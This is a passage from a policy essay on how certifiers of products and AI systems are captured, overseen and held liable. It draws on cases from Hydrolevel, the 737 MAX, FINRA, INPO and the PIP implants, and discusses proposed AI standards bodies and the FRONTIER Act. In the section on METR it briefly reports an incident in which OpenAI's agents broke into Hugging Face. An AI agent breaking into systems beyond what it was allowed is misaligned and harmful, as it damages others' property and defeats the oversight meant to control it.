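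Public registers let outsiders do some of the checking, but they usually contain names and dates rather than evidence. UKAS lists the organisations it has suspended, yet its confidentiality agreements prevent it from saying why. Certificates issued before a suspension normally remain valid unless the certifier is found to have issued them wrongly. A customer can therefore learn that its certifier has been suspended, but not whether its own certificate is affected.

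The last resort is to withdraw recognition, and accreditors rarely do this to certifiers. The quarterly figures in UKAS's *Sanctions* for the year to June 2026 show 25 withdrawals and 36 suspensions imposed by UKAS, but only two of the withdrawals and four of the suspensions concerned certification bodies. Most of the others concerned laboratories. ANAB lists 78 withdrawals for certifiers of management systems since the start of 2020. It describes 72 as voluntary, often because one certifier had bought another, and only one entry, from 2023, mentions a failure to meet requirements. Expulsions may be rare because nearly all certifiers do good work, because assessors seldom find bad work, or because certifiers resign before they are expelled. The lists don't show which of these explanations is correct.

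Where a failure came to light, someone had usually looked beyond the paperwork. State inspectors went back to the hospitals, and reporters in Dubai invented a company with false records. An accreditor for AI could similarly give certifiers a model with a known fault, without telling them it was a test, and see who found the fault. For a management certificate, the accreditor could invent a company with false records, but this would test only whether the auditors noticed the false records, not whether they could recognise a dangerous model.

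## How do certifiers fall under the influence of others?

Companies and politicians can capture a certifier without paying it. The reforms that worked in Gujarat changed who chose and paid the auditors, which would do little to prevent this kind of capture.

### The boiler committee

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) is a nonprofit that writes engineering codes, and 46 American states had adopted its boiler code. The code requires a device that shuts off the fuel when the water runs low, because a boiler short of water can explode. McDonnell & Miller (M&M) had dominated the market for these devices for decades. A newer company, Hydrolevel, sold a version with a time delay and in early 1971 won over Brooklyn Union Gas, an important M&M customer.

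The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982) describes how M&M responded. One of its vice presidents, John James, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. James and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, drafted a letter asking whether a device with a time delay met the code, and worded it to draw the answer "no". M&M sent it to ASME, whose staff passed it to the subcommittee's chairman as usual, so Hardin answered a letter he had helped write. He treated the answer as "unofficial", so he didn't have to show it to the other members. An ASME employee signed the answer without checking it and sent it on ASME's letterhead.

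The reply said that a delay might let the water fall to a dangerous level. That didn't follow, because a device mounted high enough could still cut off the fuel in time after a delay. M&M's sales staff told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

Hydrolevel demanded a correction, and in June 1972 ASME wrote that the code did not forbid delays. But James, who by then chaired the subcommittee, had suggested adding a paragraph of warning to that letter, and customers stayed wary. When the Wall Street Journal covered the story in 1974, ASME investigated and cleared everyone, without discovering that James had helped write the original inquiry. James revealed this in testimony to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel sued, but before the trial it sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

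The Supreme Court held ASME liable by six votes to three. ASME had argued that it neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. The majority answered that allowing this defence would encourage a standards body to know as little as possible about its volunteers' actions. Justice Powell, dissenting, noted that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code, and that one fraudulent answer had exposed it to crippling damages. The case later settled for $4.75 million.

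M&M did not need to bribe ASME, so auditors would have found nothing wrong in ASME's accounts. Hardin worked for a boiler insurer, which suggests that an insurer's employee is not always a neutral judge of safety. The two men also made the code look stricter than it was. A large AI developer could do something similar by persuading a committee to require a safeguard that works only on the developer's own servers. The requirement would shut out rivals that let customers download their models, whether or not it made anyone safer.

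### Who writes Europe's AI standards

Committee seats matter especially in the European Union. A company that follows standards the European Commission has accepted is presumed to meet the matching requirements of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Experts on a joint committee of two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write most of these standards.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half of the committee's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies. Civil society groups had far fewer members. Counting members measures influence only roughly, since national bodies cast the formal votes and engineers from industry often know the systems best. But the work takes years of meetings, and a large company can pay someone to attend all of them. The Commission can reject a weak standard, though by then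 it may have no other text ready.

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a federal agency for AI like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with the power to block a release. The FAA is publicly funded, so it doesn't depend on Boeing's fees. But it has long let manufacturers' employees approve much of their own companies' work on its behalf. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees had this authority, and the FAA office that oversaw them had a few dozen staff. Boeing chose these employees, whereas under an earlier system the FAA had appointed such engineers itself.

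Boeing gave the aircraft software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings made it push the nose down repeatedly on two aircraft. Both crashed, killing 346 people in total.

Several official investigations examined how the FAA approved this design. Boeing had changed MCAS during development so that it worked at low speeds and could move the tail about four times as far. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew of the change but key certification engineers did not. A panel of experts from ten aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to independently judge Boeing's plans for certifying it.

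The House Transportation Committee's final report, published in September 2020, describes the pressure on Boeing employees who were meant to act for the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Some of these employees knew that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and described the result as catastrophic. Nobody told the FAA about the test. The committee also found that FAA managers overruled their own experts on other safety questions at Boeing's request.

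Congress changed the law that December. The FAA now has to approve the people Boeing selects, and can fine supervisors who interfere with them.

Some AI proposals send people in the opposite direction, from outside into the company. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Amodei wants outside teams to have "employee-like access" to AI companies, and that OpenAI supports a House bill that would require embedded evaluators. Unlike Boeing's delegates, these evaluators would not work for the company they were checking. But they would still rely on the developer's staff to explain recent changes, and after a year of working alongside those staff, they might find it hard to accuse them of hiding something.

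### FINRA and INPO

An industry can also set up its own checker. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms, is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning a body that an industry runs or funds to set and enforce rules for its members. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes FINRA as a private nonprofit, funded by members' fees, that also licenses professionals and settles disputes.

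FINRA's power comes from the law, which requires almost every brokerage firm that deals with the public to belong to it. A firm that FINRA expels can therefore hardly stay in business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

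Critics say FINRA is too gentle with the firms that fund it. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring brokerages over investors, and that whistleblowers say it does little about problem brokers at the biggest firms. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former enforcement head, thinks its fines are so low that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label risky firms "restricted" but labelled none in the first year, although SLCG Economic Consulting counted at least 13 that deserved it. SLCG advises law firms in securities cases, so it may gain from such findings, but it used public records that others can check.

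The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has no such legal power over its members. American power companies founded it in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island reactor accident, because they feared that another accident could turn the public against every plant. INPO's teams, which include engineers from other companies' plants, visit each plant about every two years and grade it from 1 to 5. Chief executives learn in front of their peers how their plants compare, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

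INPO's criticism carries more weight because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, can close plants. In 1987 the commission shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after operators had slept on duty. INPO had been criticising the plant privately for years. After the shutdown, INPO sent the owner's board a scathing letter, and the company's president and chairman soon left. INPO's criticism evidently helped to remove executives only after the government had closed their plant.

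Critics mainly fault INPO for its secrecy. It keeps its reports from the public, arguing that plant staff would otherwise stop speaking frankly to inspectors. A campaign group sued to obtain copies held by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and lost in 1992. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether INPO is strict. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized cavity into the reactor's lid. Neither INPO nor the Commission had noticed the damage in time.

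INPO's members had unusually good reasons to discipline one another. In INPO's early years, most members were local monopolies, so they could share their mistakes without losing customers to a rival. AI companies might also suffer together after a disaster, but they compete for the same customers and staff.

### The AI companies' plan for a standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American standards body modelled on FINRA. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* argues that human-level AI is probably only a few years away. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), the industry would fund the body, the US government would oversee it, and independent members would hold most seats on its board. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for about 30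 days of testing before release. Once the tests were shown to work, frontier models from any country would have to pass them before deployment in the United States.

This plan could eventually have given the new body the government supervisor and mandatory rules that make FINRA strong. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, nonetheless wanted a precise timetable for moving from voluntary to mandatory rules, and independent audits of whether companies met the standards. Without a timetable, compliance could stay voluntary for years.

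The version that emerged in September no longer had a government supervisor. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three meant to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to start by early 2027. They had first wanted a federal role, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), the body is tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and would set standards for testing and incident reporting and certify outside auditors. The companies have not said what it could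 do to a member that broke the rules.

According to 李's Chinese summary of the same reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the body would decide which models are powerful enough to need assessment. The founders don't expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round, though their models could fall under the standards later. Some people in the industry fear that the body will become a barrier to competitors, especially open-model developers, who may have little say in the standards. This is close to Hydrolevel's situation, since companies with a product to protect would help decide what rival products must do.

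As reported, the authority would have neither compulsory membership, as FINRA does, nor the backing of an insurer and a federal regulator, as INPO does, so a developer that disliked a finding could leave. The authority might still do useful work, such as agreeing on a common format for incident reports so that companies are easier to compare. But its certificates for auditors would deserve little trust until a law, an insurer or large customers made leaving expensive, and until people outside the three companies had a real say in the rules.

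### The dispute over METR's affiliations

Critics have accused METR, the nonprofit evaluator, of bias even though AI companies don't pay it. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have singled out people at METR for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its supporters consider advanced AI a grave danger. Some White House officials and AI executives also see the existing evaluators as too close to the leading AI companies.

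Some specific facts support the second complaint. METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee also recently moved to METR. METR answered that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. People at AI companies and in AI safety add that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at frontier companies are well qualified to evaluate models.

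The reply about timing is relevant but incomplete, because people often discuss a board seat long before they take it. Nothing in Curi's report shows that the marriage affected the investigation. Still, a court would normally expect a judge to step aside in such a case, and an evaluator could easily adopt the same rule. The planned standards authority could bring the two sides even closer. Its working group has reportedly considered both Christiano and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, as science advisers, although it had not yet approached everyone on its list.

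The complaints about METR suggest opposite biases. Someone convinced that AI could be catastrophic might read an ambiguous result as alarming, while someone with friends at OpenAI might read it as reassuring. METR's refusal of company money doesn't prevent either bias, because they come from beliefs and friendships rather than funding. The best defence against both is to publish enough of each test for people with other views to repeat it.

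Choosing evaluators from outside this circle would replace one set of ties with another. Curi mentions the consultancy Booz Allen, which evaluates AI systems for its clients. Booz Allen has fewer links to effective altruism, but it earns nearly all its revenue from the US government, so it would have good reason to avoid findings that embarrass an administration.

### Political pressure on certifiers

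A government that licenses certifiers can threaten to revoke their licences, and it can choose who does the licensing. Kahn reports that the Trump administration replaced its first choice to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models, because he had once worked for Anthropic. The next director resigned after about three months without giving a reason. Companies can also try to influence who gets appointed. The Next Web's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary* relays a claim that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told President Trump that anyone appointed to a new standards body should share the president's light-touch approach. Meta declined to comment.

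In June 2026 an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. According to Axios, the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established rules. A small certifier would be less able than Anthropic to survive such treatment, so it might soften a finding that an official would dislike even if nobody had threatened the certifier.

Proving such retaliation is hard. In August 2011 the rating agency S&P took away the US government's top credit rating. In February 2013 the Justice Department sued S&P for fraud over its ratings of mortgage securities before the financial crisis. S&P called the lawsuit revenge for the downgrade, and noted that the government had not sued S&P's main rivals, which had rated many similar securities. But S&P's mortgage ratings had been poor, so the government had a good reason to sue whether or not anyone wanted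 revenge. In 2015 S&P paid $1.375 billion to settle with the department and several states, and withdrew its claim of retaliation.

A law could protect AI certifiers by listing the only grounds for removing a licence and requiring officials to publish their reasons. It could let a certifier keep working while it appealed to a court. These protections would also make it slower to remove a bad certifier, so the law would need an exception for cases such as forged test results.

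### Cooling-off periods, mixed boards and published dissent

A cooling-off period makes examiners wait before they can join a company they have examined. Since 2002, American law has barred an accounting firm from auditing a listed company if one of the company's top executives worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year. Evidence from credit ratings suggests that examiners do favor future employers, but that the bias is fairly narrow. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia found that analysts who left for a company they had rated had inflated that company's ratings before they moved, but not the ratings of other companies they covered.

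A ban on all movement between AI companies and evaluators would go too far, because it might leave evaluators without the people who best understand frontier models. The need for such people is growing quickly. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. A narrower rule could bar evaluators from examining a former employer for two years after leaving it, and from joining any company they had examined in the past year. Evaluators who came from an AI company should also have to sell their shares in it, because waiting doesn't remove a financial interest.

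Mixed boards reserve seats for different groups so that none can control a decision. UL's early cap of a third for any one interest and Hassabis's independent majority are both examples. FINRA's board already has more public members than industry members, and its critics still find it lenient. A board meets only a few times a year and depends on staff for information. ASME's volunteers came from government as well as industry, but that didn't help Hydrolevel, because one man could reply on behalf of the whole subcommittee. A rule against deciding questions that affect one's employer or its direct competitors would have stopped Hardin's deputy, James, from taking part. Requiring a second member to approve every reply would have made Hardin's letter harder to send.

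A certifier can let examiners publish their reasons for disagreeing with a finding. Members of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, can attach their own statements to its reports. If FAA engineers had been able to do this when managers overruled them, airlines and foreign regulators could have read their objections before the aircraft flew. Arthur Andersen's accounting experts also objected to Enron's methods, but investors learned of this only after Enron collapsed. An AI certifier could withhold details that would help an attacker and still disclose that, say, two of its five examiners had opposed the certificate. Staff might hesitate to sign a dissent if they hoped to work for the developer later, so publishing dissents would work best with a cooling-off period.

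## Who pays when a certifier is wrong?

Cooling-off periods and published dissents can make careless work easier to spot, but they don't compensate anyone it harms. If certifiers had to pay for damage they should have prevented, they would have a reason to be careful regardless of who funded or befriended them. But most people at risk have no contract with the certifier. If a certifier examines a toaster carelessly, the manufacturer can sue for breach of contract, while a family whose kitchen burns down usually has to persuade a court that the certifier owed it a duty of care.

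### Strangers who rely on a mark

In 1924 a lender called Ultramares advanced money to Fred Stern & Company, a rubber importer, after seeing a balance sheet that the accounting firm Touche, Niven had certified. The balance sheet showed a net worth of more than $1 million, but Stern was insolvent, and its books included about $700,000 in customers' debts that did not exist. Touche had given Stern 32 signed copies of the certificate, so the firm knew that lenders would read it, though not which ones.

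A jury awarded the lender Ultramares about $187,000 for negligence by the accounting firm Touche, but in *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931) New York's highest court ruled that Touche had owed the lender no duty of care. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that a moment's carelessness could expose accountants to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Ultramares could still sue for fraud, and Cardozo added that a jury might infer fraud from a sufficiently careless audit.

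People with physical injuries have had more success. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher* (1967), a plaintiff injured by an exploding fire extinguisher sued UL for approving the design, and a federal court in Delaware refused to throw out the claim before trial. Two years later, in *Hanberry v. Hearst*, a California court let a woman sue the publisher of Good Housekeeping after she slipped on a vinyl floor in shoes that carried the magazine's seal. The magazine had told readers that it satisfied itself that the products were good, and it profited when they believed this. The court allowed a claim for careless misstatement but refused to treat the publisher as if it had guaranteed every pair, because the seal implied only that somebody had examined samples and found the general design satisfactory.

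The distinction between injury and financial loss makes some sense, because an exploding extinguisher hurts only the few people standing near it, while any number of investors can lose money on one false balance sheet. AI could weaken this reasoning, since a single fault in a widely used model could injure thousands of people at once.

Many victims of an AI disaster would also never have heard of the certificate, but in the United States they might still have a claim. Under a rule that many American courts follow, a firm that takes on safety work for someone else can owe a duty of care to third parties if they rely on that work, if its carelessness increases the danger, or if it takes over a duty that its client owed them. A certifier that merely fails to notice a danger can argue that it neither increased the danger nor took over its client's duty.

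### Three ships and three results

Courts have disagreed about classification societies, the bodies that survey ships. In 1986 the cargo ship Nicholas H anchored off Puerto Rico with cracks in its hull. A surveyor from the Japanese society NKK called for permanent repairs, then accepted temporary ones after the owner objected. The ship sailed and sank within days, with cargo worth about $6 million. The law capped the shipowner's liability at about $500,000, so the cargo's owners sued NKK for the rest.

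The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected the claim in 1995 by four votes to one. The majority held that NKK owed the cargo owners no duty of care, even if the surveyor had been careless. They thought such a duty would upset the way shipping treaties divided losses between cargo owners and shipowners, and might lead societies to refuse ships in trouble. Lord Lloyd dissented because he saw an ordinary case of carelessness that had destroyed other people's property.

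French courts were stricter after the tanker Erika broke up off Brittany in 1999. The Italian society RINA had renewed the ship's certificate despite its poor condition. The courts convicted RINA of a pollution offence and held it liable, together with others, for about €200 million in damages. France's highest court upheld the judgment in 2012. That same year, Spain lost a lawsuit in New York against the American Bureau of Shipping, which had classed the Prestige, a tanker that sank off Galicia in 2002. The appeal court found too little evidence that the society had been reckless.

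Although the two tanker cases ended differently, both rulings are consistent with a rule that protects a classification society from claims over ordinary carelessness but not over recklessness, because the French judges found recklessness and the American judges did not.

### The implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

The longest dispute over a certifier's liability concerns Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. From late 2002, PIP filled many of its implants with an unapproved industrial gel instead of the medical silicone it had declared. The medical gel cost seven times as much, according to DW's *French court rules against regulator TUV Rhineland* (2017). DW's *European court rules women have little chance of compensation* (2017) reports that some 300,000 women in 65 countries may have been affected.

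Breast implants, unlike toasters, need an outside examiner's approval to carry the CE mark. PIP, a French implant maker, hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, which approved its quality-management system in 1997 and the implant's design file in 2004. According to TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023), the certifier never tested the implants because EU law required it to certify the management system. In March 2010, French inspectors discovered that PIP was using a different gel from the one in the approved design, and the company went into liquidation that month. Its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, was later sentenced to four years in prison. Since PIP had no money, many women with its implants sued TÜV Rheinland.

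TÜV argued that PIP had deceived its inspectors (DW, *TÜV liable in PIP trial*, 2013), but a commercial court in Toulon ruled for the women in 2013. About 1,700 women received a first payment of €3,400 each. An appeal court cleared TÜV in 2015, and Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that the women therefore technically had to return the money. In January 2017 the Toulon court ruled against TÜV again in a much larger case and ordered it to pay €3,000 each to 20,000 women.

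A month later the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a German woman's claim for €40,000. It held that a certifier of medical devices has no general duty to make surprise visits, test the devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if there are signs that a device may break the rules, the certifier must do whatever is needed to meet its obligations. Wery (2017), in *Dispositif médical non conforme*, notes that the manufacturer remains chiefly responsible, but that the ruling allows the certifier to be held liable too.

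German courts found that TÜV had met this test. In October 2018, France's highest court for civil cases, the Cour de cassation, quashed a ruling that had cleared TÜV. TÜV maintained that the fraud was "undetectable", according to Medical Xpress (2018).

The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023) describes evidence against that claim in PIP's purchasing records, which TÜV's auditors had checked. PIP deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel but did not falsify its orders of the approved gel. Those orders had fallen sharply from 2002, and in 2004 PIP bought none, although it made about 20,000 implants that year. TÜV argued that an auditor could have noticed this only by tracing one gel among many raw materials and allowing for old stock, and that nobody would do so without a reason for suspicion. The judges replied that the mismatch was itself a reason for suspicion and justified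 an unannounced visit. Such a visit would have exposed the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew an audit was coming.

French appeal courts agreed that TÜV was liable but disagreed about which women it was liable to and from what date. In February 2021 the court in Aix-en-Provence accepted claims from 13,456 women and rejected 6,205 because their documents did not prove that they had the certified model (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). Three months later the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) held TÜV liable only for a limited period beginning in September 2006 and ordered first payments of €3,000 to €6,000. A third court, in Versailles, rejected claims from more than 200 women in Sweden.

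In May 2023 the Cour de cassation confirmed that TÜV had breached its duty. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that the court overturned the Versailles decision entirely and the other two in part. The Aix court had contradicted itself by making TÜV pay for implants sold from April 2001, before the fraud began, even though it thought the auditors should have noticed the problem in November 2004. According to the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° Z 22-11.541* (2023), the Paris court had held TÜV liable from too late a date, because the suspicious records dated from before September 2006. All these cases went to the appeal court in Lyon. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) points out that Lyon's judgments could also be appealed, and that criminal courts had found the company to be a victim of PIP's fraud.

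In February 2023 the Aix court set final damages for a test group of 13 women, averaging €16,555, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). Women who still had their implants got €7,000, while those with ruptures or other complications got €21,493 on average, Monitoreamos reports. Their lawyer, who expected the total to exceed €500 million, said 35,000 others were waiting.

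In Germany the last claim failed in late 2023, after more than 240 decisions in TÜV's favour, and TÜV says that courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also rejected claims. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) cites two further rulings by France's Cour de cassation, from January and June 2024, that a certifier can be liable for not making inspections that the facts called for. A woman's chance of compensation from TÜV for the fraud has therefore depended largely on where she could sue.

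The first final awards in the French cases came 18 years after the 2004 audit, which is very late for a deterrent. At the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, €500 million due in 18 years is worth about €75 million today. TÜV's managers also could not have known in 2004 that any court would make them pay.

An AI certifier could easily face a similar choice. Suppose a developer's plan lists ten tests for dangerous abilities, but its files contain only seven results. Under the French approach, a certifier that didn't ask about the other three could be liable, even if the developer had hidden them.

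### Too little liability and too much

Suppose an audit of a frontier developer sells for $1 million, and one audit in 1,000 misses a fault that later causes $10 billion in damage. Another $200,000 of testing per audit would halve that chance. The extra testing would prevent $5 million of expected damage per audit, but a certifier that nobody can sue gains nothing by paying for it.

Full liability would give the certifier a reason to test more. But even after the extra testing, it would face expected claims of $5 million on every $1 million audit. A sensible firm would charge several times as much or refuse the work.

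A small firm might accept anyway, since it can't lose more than it owns. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. If it has assets of $50 million, the extra testing saves it only $25,000 in expected claims, so it won't spend the $200,000. Liability would then drive away careful firms with a lot to lose and leave the work to judgment-proof ones.

Certifiers can also protect themselves by promising less. TÜV's defence rested on the limited job the law gave it, which was to check PIP's procedures. An AI certifier worried about lawsuits might certify only that a developer has a written safety policy. The public would learn very little from such a certificate, even though it would almost never be wrong.

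The French rulings have not driven TÜV Rheinland out of business. The company reports revenue of €2.98 billion and an operating profit of €242.3 million for 2025, so a €500 million bill would equal about two years' profit. A nonprofit with a few dozen staff would not survive a claim a tenth of that size. After the PIP scandal, the EU made its rules for certifiers much stricter, requiring surprise audits of manufacturers at least every five years. Too few certifiers qualified under the new rules in time, and in 2023 the EU had to give manufacturers years longer to get their devices approved. Heavy liability could also cause a shortage of certifiers.

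The law can limit liability without eliminating it. German law caps the liability of a listed company's auditor at €16 million for ordinary negligence but sets no cap for gross negligence. Under a similar rule, a certifier could insure against a known maximum and would still have a good deal to lose from careless work.

### Immunity for AI certifiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would move much closer to no liability. It would have the Commerce Department license IVOs to assess how the largest AI developers manage catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

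Section 5(q) would make a licensed IVO immune from any claim for losses from such a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct. The bill's definition of wilful misconduct comes from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medicines. To meet that definition, an IVO would have to act intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, know that it had no justification, and disregard an obvious risk that was very likely to outweigh any benefit.

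Victims would have to prove all of this by "clear and convincing" evidence, a stricter standard than the usual civil one, which requires only that a claim be more likely true than not. They would lose automatically if the IVO had followed its legal obligations and the department's guidelines and recommendations. They also could not demand documents from the IVO until it had been able to ask the judge to dismiss the case and the judge had ruled on that request.

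There is a reasonable case for protecting IVOs. The country has few people who can do this work, and one lawsuit could bankrupt the organisation that employs them. IVOs would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks, and after a disaster almost any such judgment would look careless. An IVO that feared being sued might also write vaguer reports. Victims could often still sue the developer, which Section 5(q) does not protect and which would normally be far richer than the IVO.

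The bill also keeps a penalty besides damages, which is the loss of the IVO's licence. The department would have to revoke the licence if models the IVO had verified turned out not to control catastrophic risk acceptably, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. Nobody would have to win a lawsuit first, and the exception gives an IVO a reason to put problems in writing.

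But the immunity is very broad. TÜV's auditors overlooked a warning sign, and nobody showed that they wanted PIP's fraud to succeed, so under section 5(q) the women would have got nothing from TÜV. Even recklessness, the standard in the Erika and Prestige cases, would not be enough to remove the immunity. If an IVO knowingly approved a model that then helped destroy $20 billion of property without injuring anyone, the owners could not sue it.

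The rule on documents would make the exception hard to use even in a strong case. Evidence of an IVO's motives would be in its own emails, which victims could not see until their claim survived a request to dismiss it. The public version of the IVO's report would help them somewhat, but the developer could redact it to protect trade secrets or security. The threat to revoke a licence may also be weaker than it looks if only two or three IVOs exist and the department needs them all. The bill's enforcement clause sets fines of up to $1 million a day for developers that break the assessment rules, but none for IVOs.

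Immunity would also leave insurers with no reason to check an IVO's work, because an IVO that could hardly ever be made to pay for a catastrophe would have little need to insure against one. Capping damages for carelessness and requiring IVOs to carry insurance up to the cap would protect them from ruin while still giving insurers a reason to check their work.

### Protection for certified developers

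Early drafts of California's SB 813, which has since become law in a different form, offered developers a safe harbour, meaning legal protection that a firm earns by meeting a stated condition. If a model was certified when it injured someone or damaged property, the developer could use the certificate as a defence in court.

In October 2025, Axios' *Bill spotlight* described the idea as a trade in which a developer would choose to be held to a higher standard in an area such as children's safety and face less legal risk in return. Andrew Freedman, a co-founder of Fathom, which backed the bill, said this would not remove all risk but would create "a system of less risk than the industry standard". The bill had not passed that year, and Freedman expected a new version to change the type of legal protection.

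A safe harbour gives developers a strong reason to volunteer for certification. It could particularly help small companies, which can follow a published standard more easily than they can guess what a jury will think reasonable.

Critics objected that a safe harbour that blocks claims would leave injured people without compensation, even when the developer knew of a danger that the certifier had missed. It also weakens the developer's reason to do more than the standard requires, which matters a great deal when the standard is new and probably incomplete. And it makes the certificate more valuable without making it harder to get. Developers would pay a lenient certifier well for protection from lawsuits, as New York's drivers rewarded garages that were lenient on emissions tests.

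American courts have usually treated compliance with a safety rule as evidence that a company took care, but a jury can still find that the company should have done more. Medical devices are a partial exception. In 2008 the Supreme Court blocked many lawsuits over devices that the Food and Drug Administration had fully reviewed, and noted that such a review took the agency an average of 1,200 hours. In 1996 it had allowed lawsuits over a device that had gone through a quicker process, which averaged 20 hours. The Court based these decisions on the wording of the law, but they suggest the sensible principle that protection from lawsuits should depend on how thorough the review was.

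Under a weaker safe harbour, the certificate could count as evidence of care that the victim could rebut. The worst arrangement would combine a strong safe harbour with immunity for certifiers, because a person injured by a certified model might then have nobody to sue.

### What insurers could add

Insurers funded the first tests at Underwriters Laboratories (UL) because they had to pay claims for fire damage. If AI companies and their certifiers were liable for harm and bought insurance against it, insurers might again have a reason to demand good testing.

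Suppose one AI company has a 2% chance each year of causing a $100 million loss, and another has a 1% chance. Leaving aside expenses and profit, an insurer should charge the first $2 million a year and the second $1 million. The riskier company could then save $1 million a year by becoming as safe as the other. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it has to charge both about $1.5 million, and neither saves money by becoming safer. A reliable certificate would help the insurer tell them apart. Because the insurer loses money when it believes a false certificate, it has a reason to prefer strict certifiers.

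In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that insurers are often good at checking and reducing risk. Insurers set prices, but they also inspect their customers' premises, give safety advice, refuse to cover dangerous practices and pay for research into what causes accidents. An insurer that misjudges risk loses out to competitors, whereas a government inspector who does so may lose nothing. This makes insurers an attractive alternative for people who distrust both the government and AI companies.

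Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz (2022), in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*, are much more doubtful. An insurer can profit from a dangerous customer by charging enough. If it spends heavily on learning how to prevent losses, rivals can copy what it learns, and a customer it has made safer can switch to another insurer. Insurers also care only about harm they would have to pay for. If the law does not make an AI company pay for a certain harm, its insurer has no more reason to prevent that harm than the company does.

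Courts ordered PIP's insurer, Allianz, to compensate some of the women. Allianz complained that the authorities had forced it to cover PIP, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. Compulsory insurance guarantees victims some money, but if insurers must also accept every customer, they can't refuse to cover a bad one, which is their strongest way of disciplining it.

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for AI, and its record is mixed. For years, many insurers set prices largely by a customer's size and did little to check its answers to a security questionnaire. In 2022, the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a manufacturer's policy, alleging that the manufacturer had wrongly claimed to protect its servers with multi-factor authentication, a login that needs more than a password. Travelers discovered the alleged misstatement only after hackers attacked the manufacturer.

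Insurers also learned less from attacks than they might have. Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods found that lawyers often told investigators to put little in writing after a breach, in case it was used in court. Insurers became stricter only after several years of heavy losses and a wave of ransomware, in which hackers lock up a victim's files and demand payment. By late 2021 American prices had more than doubled in a year, according to the broker Marsh, and many insurers refused customers without multi-factor authentication, a useful precaution.

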